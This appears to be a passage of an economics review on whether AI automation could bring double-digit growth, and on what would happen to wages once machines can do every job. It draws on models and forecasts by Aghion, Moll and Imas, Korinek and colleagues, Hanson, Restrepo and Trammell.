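Within the range of elasticities in these models, growth depends more on the pace of automation than on the elasticity. The table is based on Aghion and colleagues' model, with no other technical progress and enough investment to build the machines.

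| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Growth, elasticity 0.3 | Growth, elasticity 0.5 | Growth, elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2.4% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| 4% (about the rate in the computer industry) | 5.7% | 8% | 10% |
| 15% | 21% | 30% | 38% |

If the human share of tasks fell by 1.7 per cent a year, it would take about 78 years to go from 19 to 5 per cent, compared with less than nine years if it fell by 15 per cent a year.

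Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the historical pace is a poor guide because AI systems now learn general skills that carry over between tasks, whereas earlier machines did one job each. It predicts that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they can't show whether such a change has begun. The most uncertain step in the argument is extending a trend in mental tasks to physical ones. Firms also need time to adopt machines that can do new tasks.

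### Whether people always keep some tasks

If machines take over every task, human labour no longer limits output, whatever the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Bayesian Investor makes this point against Jones and Tonetti, but it also holds in Jones and Tonetti's own model, where growth explodes once the last human task is automated. The remaining weak links would be things like energy, which limit machines as well.

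Jones and Tonetti list work that people may keep for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. The reasons differ. Rewiring is hard for today's robots, but a building's owner won't care who did it if the lights work. In sport, people would still want to watch human players even if robots played better. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly notes that customers still pay for baristas even though machines can already pour coffee.

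People might also invent new tasks for themselves as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues mention this as another possible reason growth has been so steady. Inventing new tasks is less likely to limit growth after full automation, because machines that can do nearly any job could do most of the new tasks too.

How much a remaining human task slows growth also depends on where it comes in production. In the models above, every task is an input to a single product, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers holds back everything, including steel. But in Binder's tables, steel mills and power stations buy almost nothing from kindergartens. Parents who insisted on human teachers would spend a growing share of their income on them, which would slow measured GDP growth, but robots could go on building factories. A rule that a human engineer must inspect every new power station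 would restrict growth much more, since every factory needs electricity.

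## How soon growth could rise: adoption, demand and the evidence so far

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI to keep improving explosively, and they accept that a textbook Solow model can produce double-digit growth once capital replaces labour. But they think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in rich countries in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, though they call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent.

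### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold. The last column of the table draws on the growth models described earlier.

| Assumption | How it could fail | What failure would do to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | Firms adopt AI slowly, or in only some industries | Mostly delay it |
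| People keep spending heavily on what machines make | Spending moves to human-only services or scarce materials | Slow it for as long as the spending pattern lasts |
| Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Owners neither spend nor invest their income | Stop it, or even shrink the economy |
| AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value | Attacks damage firms and infrastructure | Set it back, repeatedly if attacks continue |
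| AI automates research, so technology advances explosively | New ideas get harder to find too quickly | Keep it from accelerating |

Fast growth may not need the last assumption, since Binder's robot economy doubles in one to two years without any new technology. The assumptions are also related, because an AI that could automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would therefore be higher than the 17 per cent it would be if they were independent.

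Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Doubling income in that time takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and a tenfold increase takes 16.6 per cent. This check is useful for an average rate, but less so for the rate at the end of the period. If growth rose steadily from 2 to 10 per cent over 15 years, income would be only about 2.5 times as large at the end, which is much more plausible than a tenfold increase.

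Moll has bet against explosive growth, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). If American GDP per person grows by at least 15 per cent within a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Otherwise the philosopher William MacAskill will pay Moll $10,000. Moll comes out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is below 20 per cent, so the bet shows that Moll thinks the chance is lower than that, but not how much lower. Moll would still win if growth reached 12 per cent, even though that would contradict the 4 to 5 per cent baseline.

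### Whether delay only postpones fast growth

New technology often spreads slowly. American telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace their operators with machines that already existed. Imas gives this example in Patel's podcast interview *What remains scarce after AGI?*. Licensing rules and legal liability could also slow the replacement of lawyers and doctors.

Such delays would postpone fast growth without changing how fast an automated economy could grow. If firms finished adopting capable machines in 2060 instead of 2040, the economy in Hanson's model would still double every 18 months, but starting 20 years later. Moll and Imas don't dispute this, since they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* likewise treats the speed of growth after human-level AI as a separate question.

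But this reply works only if automation raises the growth rate permanently. If it brings a one-time gain, slow adoption does make growth slower. Suppose AI makes an economy four times as productive and then has no further effect. If the gain arrives over 15 years, it adds growth of 9.7 per cent a year, but over 40 years it adds 3.5 per cent. Automation would produce this sort of limited gain if there were weak links that people never gave up.

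Growth could still become fast before most firms adopt the technology, as in Binder's example of a small, separate robot economy. That growth could begin only once robots could do every job the robot economy needs.

### Whether output could go unsold

Full automation would remove the wages that most people live on, so it could also reduce demand. Imas illustrates this risk in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over all the work, the workers have nothing to spend, and the owners buy only 200 items a day. Most of the machines stand idle, although together they could produce 10,000 items a day.

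In Imas's model, people spend a basic amount whatever their income, plus a fraction of what they earn. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents. Firms produce only what people buy, so output is

Y = b / (1 − m)

where b is basic spending and m is the average fraction of income that people spend. At first labour earns 60 per cent of income, so m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. With b at 38, output is 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5 per cent and prices by 30 per cent. The fraction m falls to 0.235, while basic spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output drops to 52.

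The result depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. With these numbers, if basic spending rose by half, output would shrink only once the labour share fell below 33 per cent. If basic spending doubled, the labour share would have to fall below 6 per cent for output to shrink. If basic spending rose to more than 2.1 times its old level, output would grow even if nobody earned a wage.

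This version of the model also leaves out investment, so the money that owners don't spend disappears. In reality they could use it to build factories, which creates demand just as buying coconuts does, so Imas adds investment in a second version. To keep output at 100 after wages collapse, people would have to invest more than 50 per cent of output, up from 15 per cent. Interest rates would normally fall until firms borrowed that much. If rates can't fall far enough, output drops to about 37.

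The fastest growth in Hanson's and Binder's models requires investing more than half of output, though even half sounds unrealistic today. Owners who consume little would therefore speed up growth, if new machines were worth building. Machines that could do any job would be very profitable at first, so interest rates would be more likely to rise than to get stuck at a floor.

Demand would collapse only if owners reached a hard limit on what they want and also refused to invest their savings. In the interview, Imas calls this combination improbable. Trammell had objected that the essay's conditions were very implausible, and Imas replied that showing this was the point. Patel adds that the richest people already choose to invest, citing Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn his Meta shares into spending money but prefers that the company build more data centres. Imas also expects wages to disappear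 gradually, governments to step in before output shrinks, and people to find new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel.

Weaker demand could still slow growth without reversing it, and Imas thinks it could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. If workers lose their wages this year and owners don't start building new factories until next year, sales will fall in between. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains more broadly that almost all economic studies of AI are about how much it raises productivity, and few are about what people would want the extra output for.

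Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation can shrink an economy more slowly. In the model, young people save part of their wages, and those savings pay for machines. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers to write new code. Wages fall, young people save less, and the stock of machines shrinks. In one simulation with a low saving rate, national income rises by 7.8 per cent, then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level, and the economy loses 65 per cent of its capital. With a high saving rate, people end up permanently better off. The economy could shrink in the same way after full automation, but only if income went to people who consumed it instead of investing it.

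### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate how different rates of AI progress and adoption would affect the American economy by the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper. It divides workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others, such as construction and nursing assistance. In its scenarios, AI affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations, which employ 62 per cent of workers.

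Four numbers determine most of the results: how much work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, how much more productive it makes them, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. For mid-2026, AI can affect 14 per cent of work and people use it for about a tenth of that, or roughly 1.4 per cent of all their work. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

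| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Work that AI is able to affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
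| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Even the extreme scenario is far from full automation. In it, AI replaces people in 27 per cent of their work (90 per cent of 30 per cent), and robots don't advance. That is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Double-digit growth therefore doesn't require machines to do nearly everything. Potlogea and Ho found the same with the GATE model.

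If the continuous growth rate of 15.4 per cent lasted, the economy would double in 4.5 years. That rate would also be just enough for MacAskill to win the bet. But most of this growth comes from AI spreading rapidly through cognitive work, and it would slow once AI had taken over that work, unless robots or faster research kept it going. Research contributes little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent, because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

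In the extreme scenario, owners of capital receive the whole gain. The economy is 32 per cent larger than it would be without AI, but workers get 45 per cent of it, so their total income is about the same as without AI. Income from capital is 81 per cent higher. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, and wages elsewhere are 34 per cent higher because those workers have become relatively scarce. A yearly transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off.

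Average wages depend on how quickly people can build data centres and other capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises by 3 per cent when the price of renting it rises by 1 per cent. In their extreme scenario, GDP would then be 32 per cent higher than without AI, and the average wage 10 per cent higher. If the supply of capital rose by only 1 per cent, GDP would be 21 per cent higher and the average wage 9 per cent lower. If people could build unlimited capital without any rise in its price, GDP would be 43 per cent higher and the average wage 30 per cent higher.

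The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues give them no probabilities. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the work considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates changes that are already visible. The model leaves out shortfalls in demand, so it can't be used to assess whether output would go unsold.

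### What forecasters expect

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ widely, largely because they start from different assumptions. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula but reach very different results. Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Cunningham's (2025) collection of forecasts includes one of 15 per cent over about the same period, which assumes that AI can do up to a quarter of current work.

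*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median forecast of 2.5 per cent growth for the American economy, only half a percentage point above the usual official and private medium-run forecasts. The forecast is close to the modest scenario, even though the median respondent in every group, including the general public, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030.

Korinek and colleagues instead asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how quickly displaced workers would find new jobs. They put each person's answers into their model. The median result was 5.3 per cent growth in 2030, and the middle half of the results ran from about 3 to 10 per cent.

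When asked directly, the public predicts growth of 2.5 per cent, but its expectations of AI imply about twice that. The gap is only suggestive, because the two surveys questioned different people in different ways. People may not have worked out what their own expectations imply, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

### What investment implies

Companies also reveal what they expect by how much they spend. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, look at investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together, these companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026 and about $1,090 billion in 2027.

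Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI must have become for this spending to break even. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, $155 billion a year was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. Expanding that stock to 2.7 times its size and maintaining it for three more years would cost about $2,450 billion, which is what the companies will spend from 2024 to 2027. In the model, companies want capital in proportion to productivity, so productivity must have risen 2.7-fold too. The AI sector produced about 3 per cent of output before this rise, which therefore adds about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030.

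Only that 5 per cent comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 per cent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in each of 2029 and 2030. One further jump would bring the total gain to 20 per cent of GDP, and two would bring it to 58 per cent. Even a 58 per cent gain, spread over seven years, is 6.8 per cent a year on top of ordinary growth. The fastest long episode of growth on their list is Japan's after 1945, when income per person rose tenfold in 25 years, or 9.6 per cent a year.

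The calculation reflects what managers believe, and they could be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Each AI company may also be investing in the hope of dominating a market that only one can dominate. If so, their combined spending overstates the gain that any of them could reasonably expect.

### Nordhaus's tests and the current figures

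Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed testing for signs that should appear in economic statistics before growth accelerates sharply. Productivity should grow faster, capital should take a larger share of income and grow faster than output, and computers and software should make up a larger share of capital. It should also become easier to replace labour with capital. Nordhaus concluded that a sharp acceleration was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates these tests every month, and in July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

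The lab warns that its indicators could point to explosive growth without proving that it is coming. The opposite error is also possible, because a small sector can grow very quickly before it noticeably affects national totals. Suppose a fully automated sector produces 0.1 per cent of output and doubles every year while the rest of the economy stands still. It adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and 0.8 in the fourth, both hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, but 6 in the seventh.

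The most recent American figures don't show a transformation either. In the last quarter of 2025, GDP was 2.2 per cent higher than a year earlier, and AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the increase, according to figures that Wachter and Wachter cite. Companies are building AI capacity, but the investment figures don't yet show what it will produce. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in Fortune (2026) that productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, but cautioned that it would take several more such periods to confirm a trend.

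The labour share is still about 60 per cent. Economists disagree about whether it has fallen in recent decades, partly because statisticians have changed how they measure it. There is also little sign of mass job losses. In Patel's interview, Imas notes that the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs is at its highest since 2000, and sees at most slightly weaker hiring of junior software developers.

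These figures can't yet distinguish between the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which barely differ before the end of 2027.

### Signs that would distinguish the views

Growth and unemployment figures will help, but other signs would show why growth was fast or slow.

| Sign | Slow adoption or weak links | Fast growth from automation | Collapse in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Falls slowly or stays steady | Falls quickly | Falls quickly |
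| Interest rates | Change little | Rise | Fall as far as they can |
| Machines | Often wait for human work | Run at full capacity | Stand idle |
| Labour needed across supply chains | Remains substantial | Approaches zero | Approaches zero |

Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP compares countries, or years within one country, reasonably well, but is a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures is more prosperous. Moll could therefore win his bet with MacAskill even if machines had transformed the economy.

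Interest rates give some evidence of whether investors expect very fast growth, but they don't settle the question. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the prospect of further jumps in productivity would raise the rate on safe loans by only about half a percentage point, because people also save more when the future is uncertain. Rates could therefore stay fairly low even if investors thought very fast growth was possible.

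The price of computing may give an earlier signal, since its long fall is part of the evidence for weak links. But Patel says that renting an Nvidia H100 chip now costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out. The higher price could mean that AI has created far more uses for computing, though shortages of memory and other parts could also explain it.

The most direct sign of full automation would be a product made without human labour anywhere in its supply chain, including the making of the machines that produce it. No product comes close yet. Trammell points out that capital earns only about half of the income from American computers and electronics, counting every stage of production, and that this share has been very stable.

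## Wages when machines can do every job

A fully automated economy could be hundreds of times richer than today's and still have lower wages. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share, and full automation would raise the first and lower the second. Suppose each worker produces 100 units a year and earns 60. If output per worker rises tenfold and the labour share falls to 6 per cent, the wage is still 60. With a labour share of 12 per cent the wage doubles, and with 1 per cent it falls to 10. If many people lose their jobs, total labour income can fall even while the average wage rises.

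A falling labour share therefore need not mean falling pay. In the extreme scenario for 2030 from Korinek and colleagues, the labour share drops from 60 to 45 per cent, yet the average wage ends up 10 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling American labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output by more than it cut labour's share. This estimate depends on the unit they use for capital per hour of work, and using thousands of dollars instead of dollars could reverse its sign. It also describes an economy that still needs workers, so it may not apply once machines can do every job.

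### Pay that falls with the price of computers

In Hanson's growth model, once machine workers become worth building, wages fall with the price of computers, because people earn the same as machines that do the same work.

With an interest rate of about 47 per cent and computer prices falling at a continuous rate of 35 per cent a year, a machine worker must earn about 82 per cent of its price each year to cover both. If a machine that does one person's work costs $73,000, it earns about $60,000 a year. The person earns the same, which is $30 an hour for 2,000 hours. Two years later the machine costs half as much and the person earns $15 an hour. The hourly wage falls to 94 cents after ten years and 3 cents after twenty.

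The model measures wages by what they can buy, so the fall in wages already accounts for cheaper goods. Wages fall because machine workers multiply 2.2-fold every year while the buildings and equipment they use grow by only 57 per cent, which leaves each worker, human or machine, with less and less to work with.

Pay for physical work might fall less far, because a robot's body may not get cheaper as fast as its processor. Suppose the body costs $30,000, Binder's figure for mass production, and lasts three years. At an interest rate of 47 per cent, its owner must recover about $24,000 a year, or just under $3 an hour if the robot runs almost nonstop. If that cost stayed constant, pay for physical work would stop falling at around $3 an hour plus the cost of computing and electricity.

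### Why pay can fall below the cost of living

Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a lower limit on wages. If pay fell below what people needed to live, some of them died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. Machine workers remove this limit. They stay in use at any wage that covers their own costs, so the supply of labour doesn't shrink when people can no longer live on the wage.

Food could also become more expensive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes a future in which machines use so much of the land and energy needed to grow food that a person might work every day and still not earn enough to eat. The essay puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are the author's guesses, and they allow for laws that protect workers and for customers who prefer human workers.

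Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because people also have income from investments. But anyone with no income besides wages would depend on help from others.

### The race between automation and investment

In Hanson's model, machine workers multiply as soon as they become profitable. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look more closely at the years before machines can do everything. They divide all work into small tasks that complement one another, and order them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do more of the tasks, and a machine does as much as a worker at each task it can do.

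Automating a task affects wages in two ways. It frees people for the tasks only they can do, which raises output and pay. But it also puts more people on each of those tasks, so one more worker adds less output. People earn more than machines as long as there are more machines on each automated task than workers on each human one. With ten machines per worker, this lasts until machines can do 91 per cent of tasks (10 out of 11). After that, some people have to do automated tasks alongside machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

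Wages can fall steeply before machines can do every job. In one example with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 per cent, although people are still the only ones who can do a tenth of the work.

Wages fall later when there are more machines. With 100 machines per worker, people keep their advantage until machines can do 99 per cent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether automation makes people less scarce faster than investment makes machines less scarce. The table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run formula to their main assumptions, in an economy where some tasks always remain for people.

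| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages collapse |

In the model, faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9 per cent a year, because people can build machines quickly enough to keep up. Above that rate, a shortage of machines limits wages. The threshold is this high because each machine produces output worth half its cost every year. It would be lower in an economy that built capital more slowly.

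Korinek and Suh also simulate four specific futures.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks after 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks after 5 years | Eventually grows 18% a year, starting sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
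| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, the rest slowly | Speeds up early | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. At 18 per cent growth, the economy doubles in just under four years. In the simulations where wages collapse, they fall to about 36 per cent of their starting level. In the last scenario, they recover because people eventually build enough machines to make the remaining human work scarce again.

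Trammell objects that the low wage Korinek and Suh find after full automation is arbitrary. They fit a production function to today's economy, then make machines perfect replacements for people while holding one other parameter fixed. Holding a different combination of parameters fixed would fit today's economy just as well and could produce almost any wage. This is a good objection, and it means we can't use the simulations to predict whether pay would end up below today's. It doesn't undermine the finding that workers can suddenly stop being scarce.

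Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If minerals or other fixed resources earn 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years, because the limited supply of these resources slows investment. If machines also do research, better technology raises everyone's pay, even after wages have collapsed.

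A government could also keep wages rising by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would maximise wage growth by leaving automation unrestricted for 14 years and then slowing it. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have produced.

### Pay equal to the computing a worker saves

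A firm that uses computing to replace an accountant can't use the same computing to design a power station. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, bases a theory of wages on this tradeoff. In the model, enough computing can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, and the supply of computing keeps growing.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if, without more of it, the economy either can't keep growing or can do so only if the price of that work rises without limit. Producing energy, delivering goods and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Other work is supplementary. It has value, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

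Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, because if only people did it, its price would keep rising until firms found it worthwhile to use computing instead. People can still do the same work alongside machines, but they earn only the value of the computing they save. Suppose a machine needs 100 units of computing to do an hour of a plumber's work, and each unit could produce 30 cents' worth of goods elsewhere. The plumber then earns $30 an hour. If the economy gets a thousand times more computing, it produces about a thousand times more goods, but each unit of computing still adds 30 cents, so the plumber's wage stays at $30 an hour.

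Better software changes the plumber's pay only if it reduces the computing needed for some jobs more than for others. If programmers halved the computing needed for every kind of work, each unit of computing would produce twice as much and the plumber's pay would stay the same. If they halved it for plumbing alone, the plumber's pay would fall by about half.

People may continue to do all supplementary work, but the cost of replacing them with computing would still limit their wages. If actors earned more than that, theatres would replace them. Restrepo applies this even to work that seems to need a human touch. A therapist may have qualities that a machine lacks, but enough computing could make up for them with constant availability and perfect knowledge of the patient. This argument is plausible for medical diagnosis but much less so for a friend's wedding speech.

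Pay in Restrepo's model stops rising but doesn't collapse as it does in Hanson's, because the two models assume different inputs to production. In Hanson's model, computers get cheaper relative to the buildings and other capital that workers use, so workers become too plentiful. In Restrepo's, computing does all the work and no other input is scarce, so everything grows in proportion.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before. A small group of them could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. A competitive economy already gets as much as possible from its workers, so they must be worth at least as much where they are. The proof fails if the zone also needs land, energy or tools, because it would have to outbid the machine economy for them. If the supply of those resources were fixed, wages and rents together would still be higher than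 before, but that wouldn't help a worker who owned no land.

The labour share still falls towards zero, though perhaps not at once. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computers' total capacity. If computing grew 3.3-fold a year, as AI computing has recently, it would match the brains' capacity in roughly 8 to 13 years, and the labour share could then be at most a half. After ten more years of that growth, it would be below 0.001 per cent.

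Wages during the transition to full automation depend on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although pay in particular occupations may fall for a time. If software is the limit, people with skills that machines still lack can earn very high wages, but they lose much of that income as soon as a program can do the last of their tasks.

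The ceiling can also rise. When machines do research in Restrepo's model, better technology makes each unit of computing more productive, and the computing that a worker saves becomes more valuable. If computing grows by 30 per cent a year and ideas get harder to find at the rate estimated for the whole economy, the model implies that output grows by 40 per cent a year and wages by 10 per cent.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

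Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. People can gain from trading with machines even if the machines are better at everything, because each side can specialise in what it is relatively good at.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can cook ten meals or do ten repairs, and a person can cook two meals or do one repair. Cooking one more meal means one fewer repair if a machine does it, but only half a repair fewer if a person does, so people have a comparative advantage in cooking. If there are only a few machines, they do repairs and people cook, and meals may be valuable enough for people to earn good wages.

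Once there are many machines, some of them also cook. A meal costs the same as a repair, because a machine can do either job in six minutes. If an hour of machine time costs 50 cents, a meal costs 5 cents, and a person who cooks two meals an hour earns 10 cents. The person can still find work, and cooking pays twice as much as repairing. But doubling the number of machines again roughly doubles output without raising the person's hourly pay, which remains a fifth of the price of an hour of machine time.

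Restrepo makes the same point about a small country that trades with a very large one. The large country makes both goods and sets their relative price. People can therefore use comparative advantage to choose a job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will pay enough to live on.

### When wages keep rising

Pay can rise much further if machines and people remain even slightly complementary. Trammell and Korinek show that in this case, with constant returns to scale and a single kind of capital, adding machines always raises the average wage. Machines that can produce everything on their own may still produce a little more with people's help. In Trammell's simple formula for such an economy, output is (√machines + √workers)² and the elasticity of substitution is two.

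| Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% |

If machines are imperfect substitutes for workers, wages can rise fiftyfold while labour's share of income falls from a half to a hundredth. If they were perfect substitutes, extra machines would leave wages unchanged. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, both groups gain on average from trading with each other, although existing workers with the same skills as the newcomers may earn less.

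Trammell uses this reasoning against the common argument that wages will fall because nobody will pay a person well if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do an hour's valuable work, the electricity itself becomes valuable, and the owners of power stations can charge a lot for it. Cheap robots in one occupation would lower pay there, but robots in every occupation would increase the supply of everything at once. This answer fails if the number of robots and power stations can grow much faster than the supply of the other things that production needs, as in Hanson's model.

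Wages can also fall because machines compete with workers for capital. A delivery driver needs a van, but the same steel and money could be used to build robots. If robots become productive enough, investors will stop buying vans for people. In Trammell and Korinek's example, people work with equipment in one part of the economy and robots work alone in another. If equipment earns a third of the income where people work, wages rise only if technology for human work improves more than half as fast as the robots do. If robots improve by 10 per cent a year, that technology must improve by more than 5 per cent. Companies may have little reason to develop it if robots are the larger market.

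### How land changes the result

Land and other fixed resources lower wages because more machines have to share them. In Trammell and Korinek's model, where these resources keep a constant share of income, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is less than one divided by that share. If the share is 5 per cent, the limit is 20, so wages rise unless machines are almost perfect substitutes for people. If the share is 20 per cent, the limit is 5.

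The table shows the wage the formula gives once output has grown a thousandfold, starting from a wage of 1. It assumes that all technical progress makes machines more productive and none of it helps people directly.

| Elasticity between machines and people | No land constraint | Land earns 5% | Land earns 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 26 | 13 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| Infinite (perfect replacement) | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

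Land and other natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income today. If that share stayed the same, limited land would do little to lower wages. Even if machines could perfectly replace workers, pay would fall by only 30 per cent while the economy doubled ten times. But the share could rise as the economy grew, and Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation only for economies not too different from today's.

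For many years, even after machines can do every job, Epoch AI expects new technology to raise wages by more than scarce land lowers them. It is pessimistic about later centuries because physical limits would eventually slow innovation, and additional machines would then push wages down. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a strong argument that wages can't rise forever, but it has little bearing on the next hundred years, in which 1 per cent annual growth would not even triple productivity.

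### Services that only people can provide

Even when a machine can do everything a person can do, some customers care whether a person does the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls human-only services the relational sector, and counts live performance, hospitality, teaching and care among them. Starbucks, for example, automated much of its coffee-making, then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas per shop.

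Imas expects this sector to grow because people want different things as they get richer. When machines made farming more productive, people spent the savings on manufactured goods and later services, not just more food. Imas cites a 2021 study in which Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri attribute more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in prices. If machines make ordinary goods cheap, spending could shift again, towards things that are desirable because others can't have them.

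An experiment with art prints gives some support to this. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 per cent more if it was the only copy, and a print made with AI 21 per cent more, perhaps because they assumed a machine could always make another. The result concerns rarity in art and may not apply to work such as nursing or driving a bus.

Imas also notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. This figure probably overstates the demand for human workers in particular, because many patients mainly want to get well and many parents mainly want their children to learn to read. Nobody yet knows how much more they would pay for a human if a robot achieved the same result. Korinek and Suh suggest that customers might not be able to tell the difference, since a robot priest could deliberately make human mistakes.

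Trammell's main doubt comes from history. Commenting on Imas's essay, Trammell notes that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. Average incomes have since risen hundreds of times over, yet people spend almost none of their income on human performers, mostly because inventors have kept creating other things to buy. Advanced AI would produce new goods even faster. Imas argues that craftsmen declined because most households were too poor to choose a handmade chair over a cheap one, and that they may choose the handmade one once they are rich. Imas's category also includes much more than performers.

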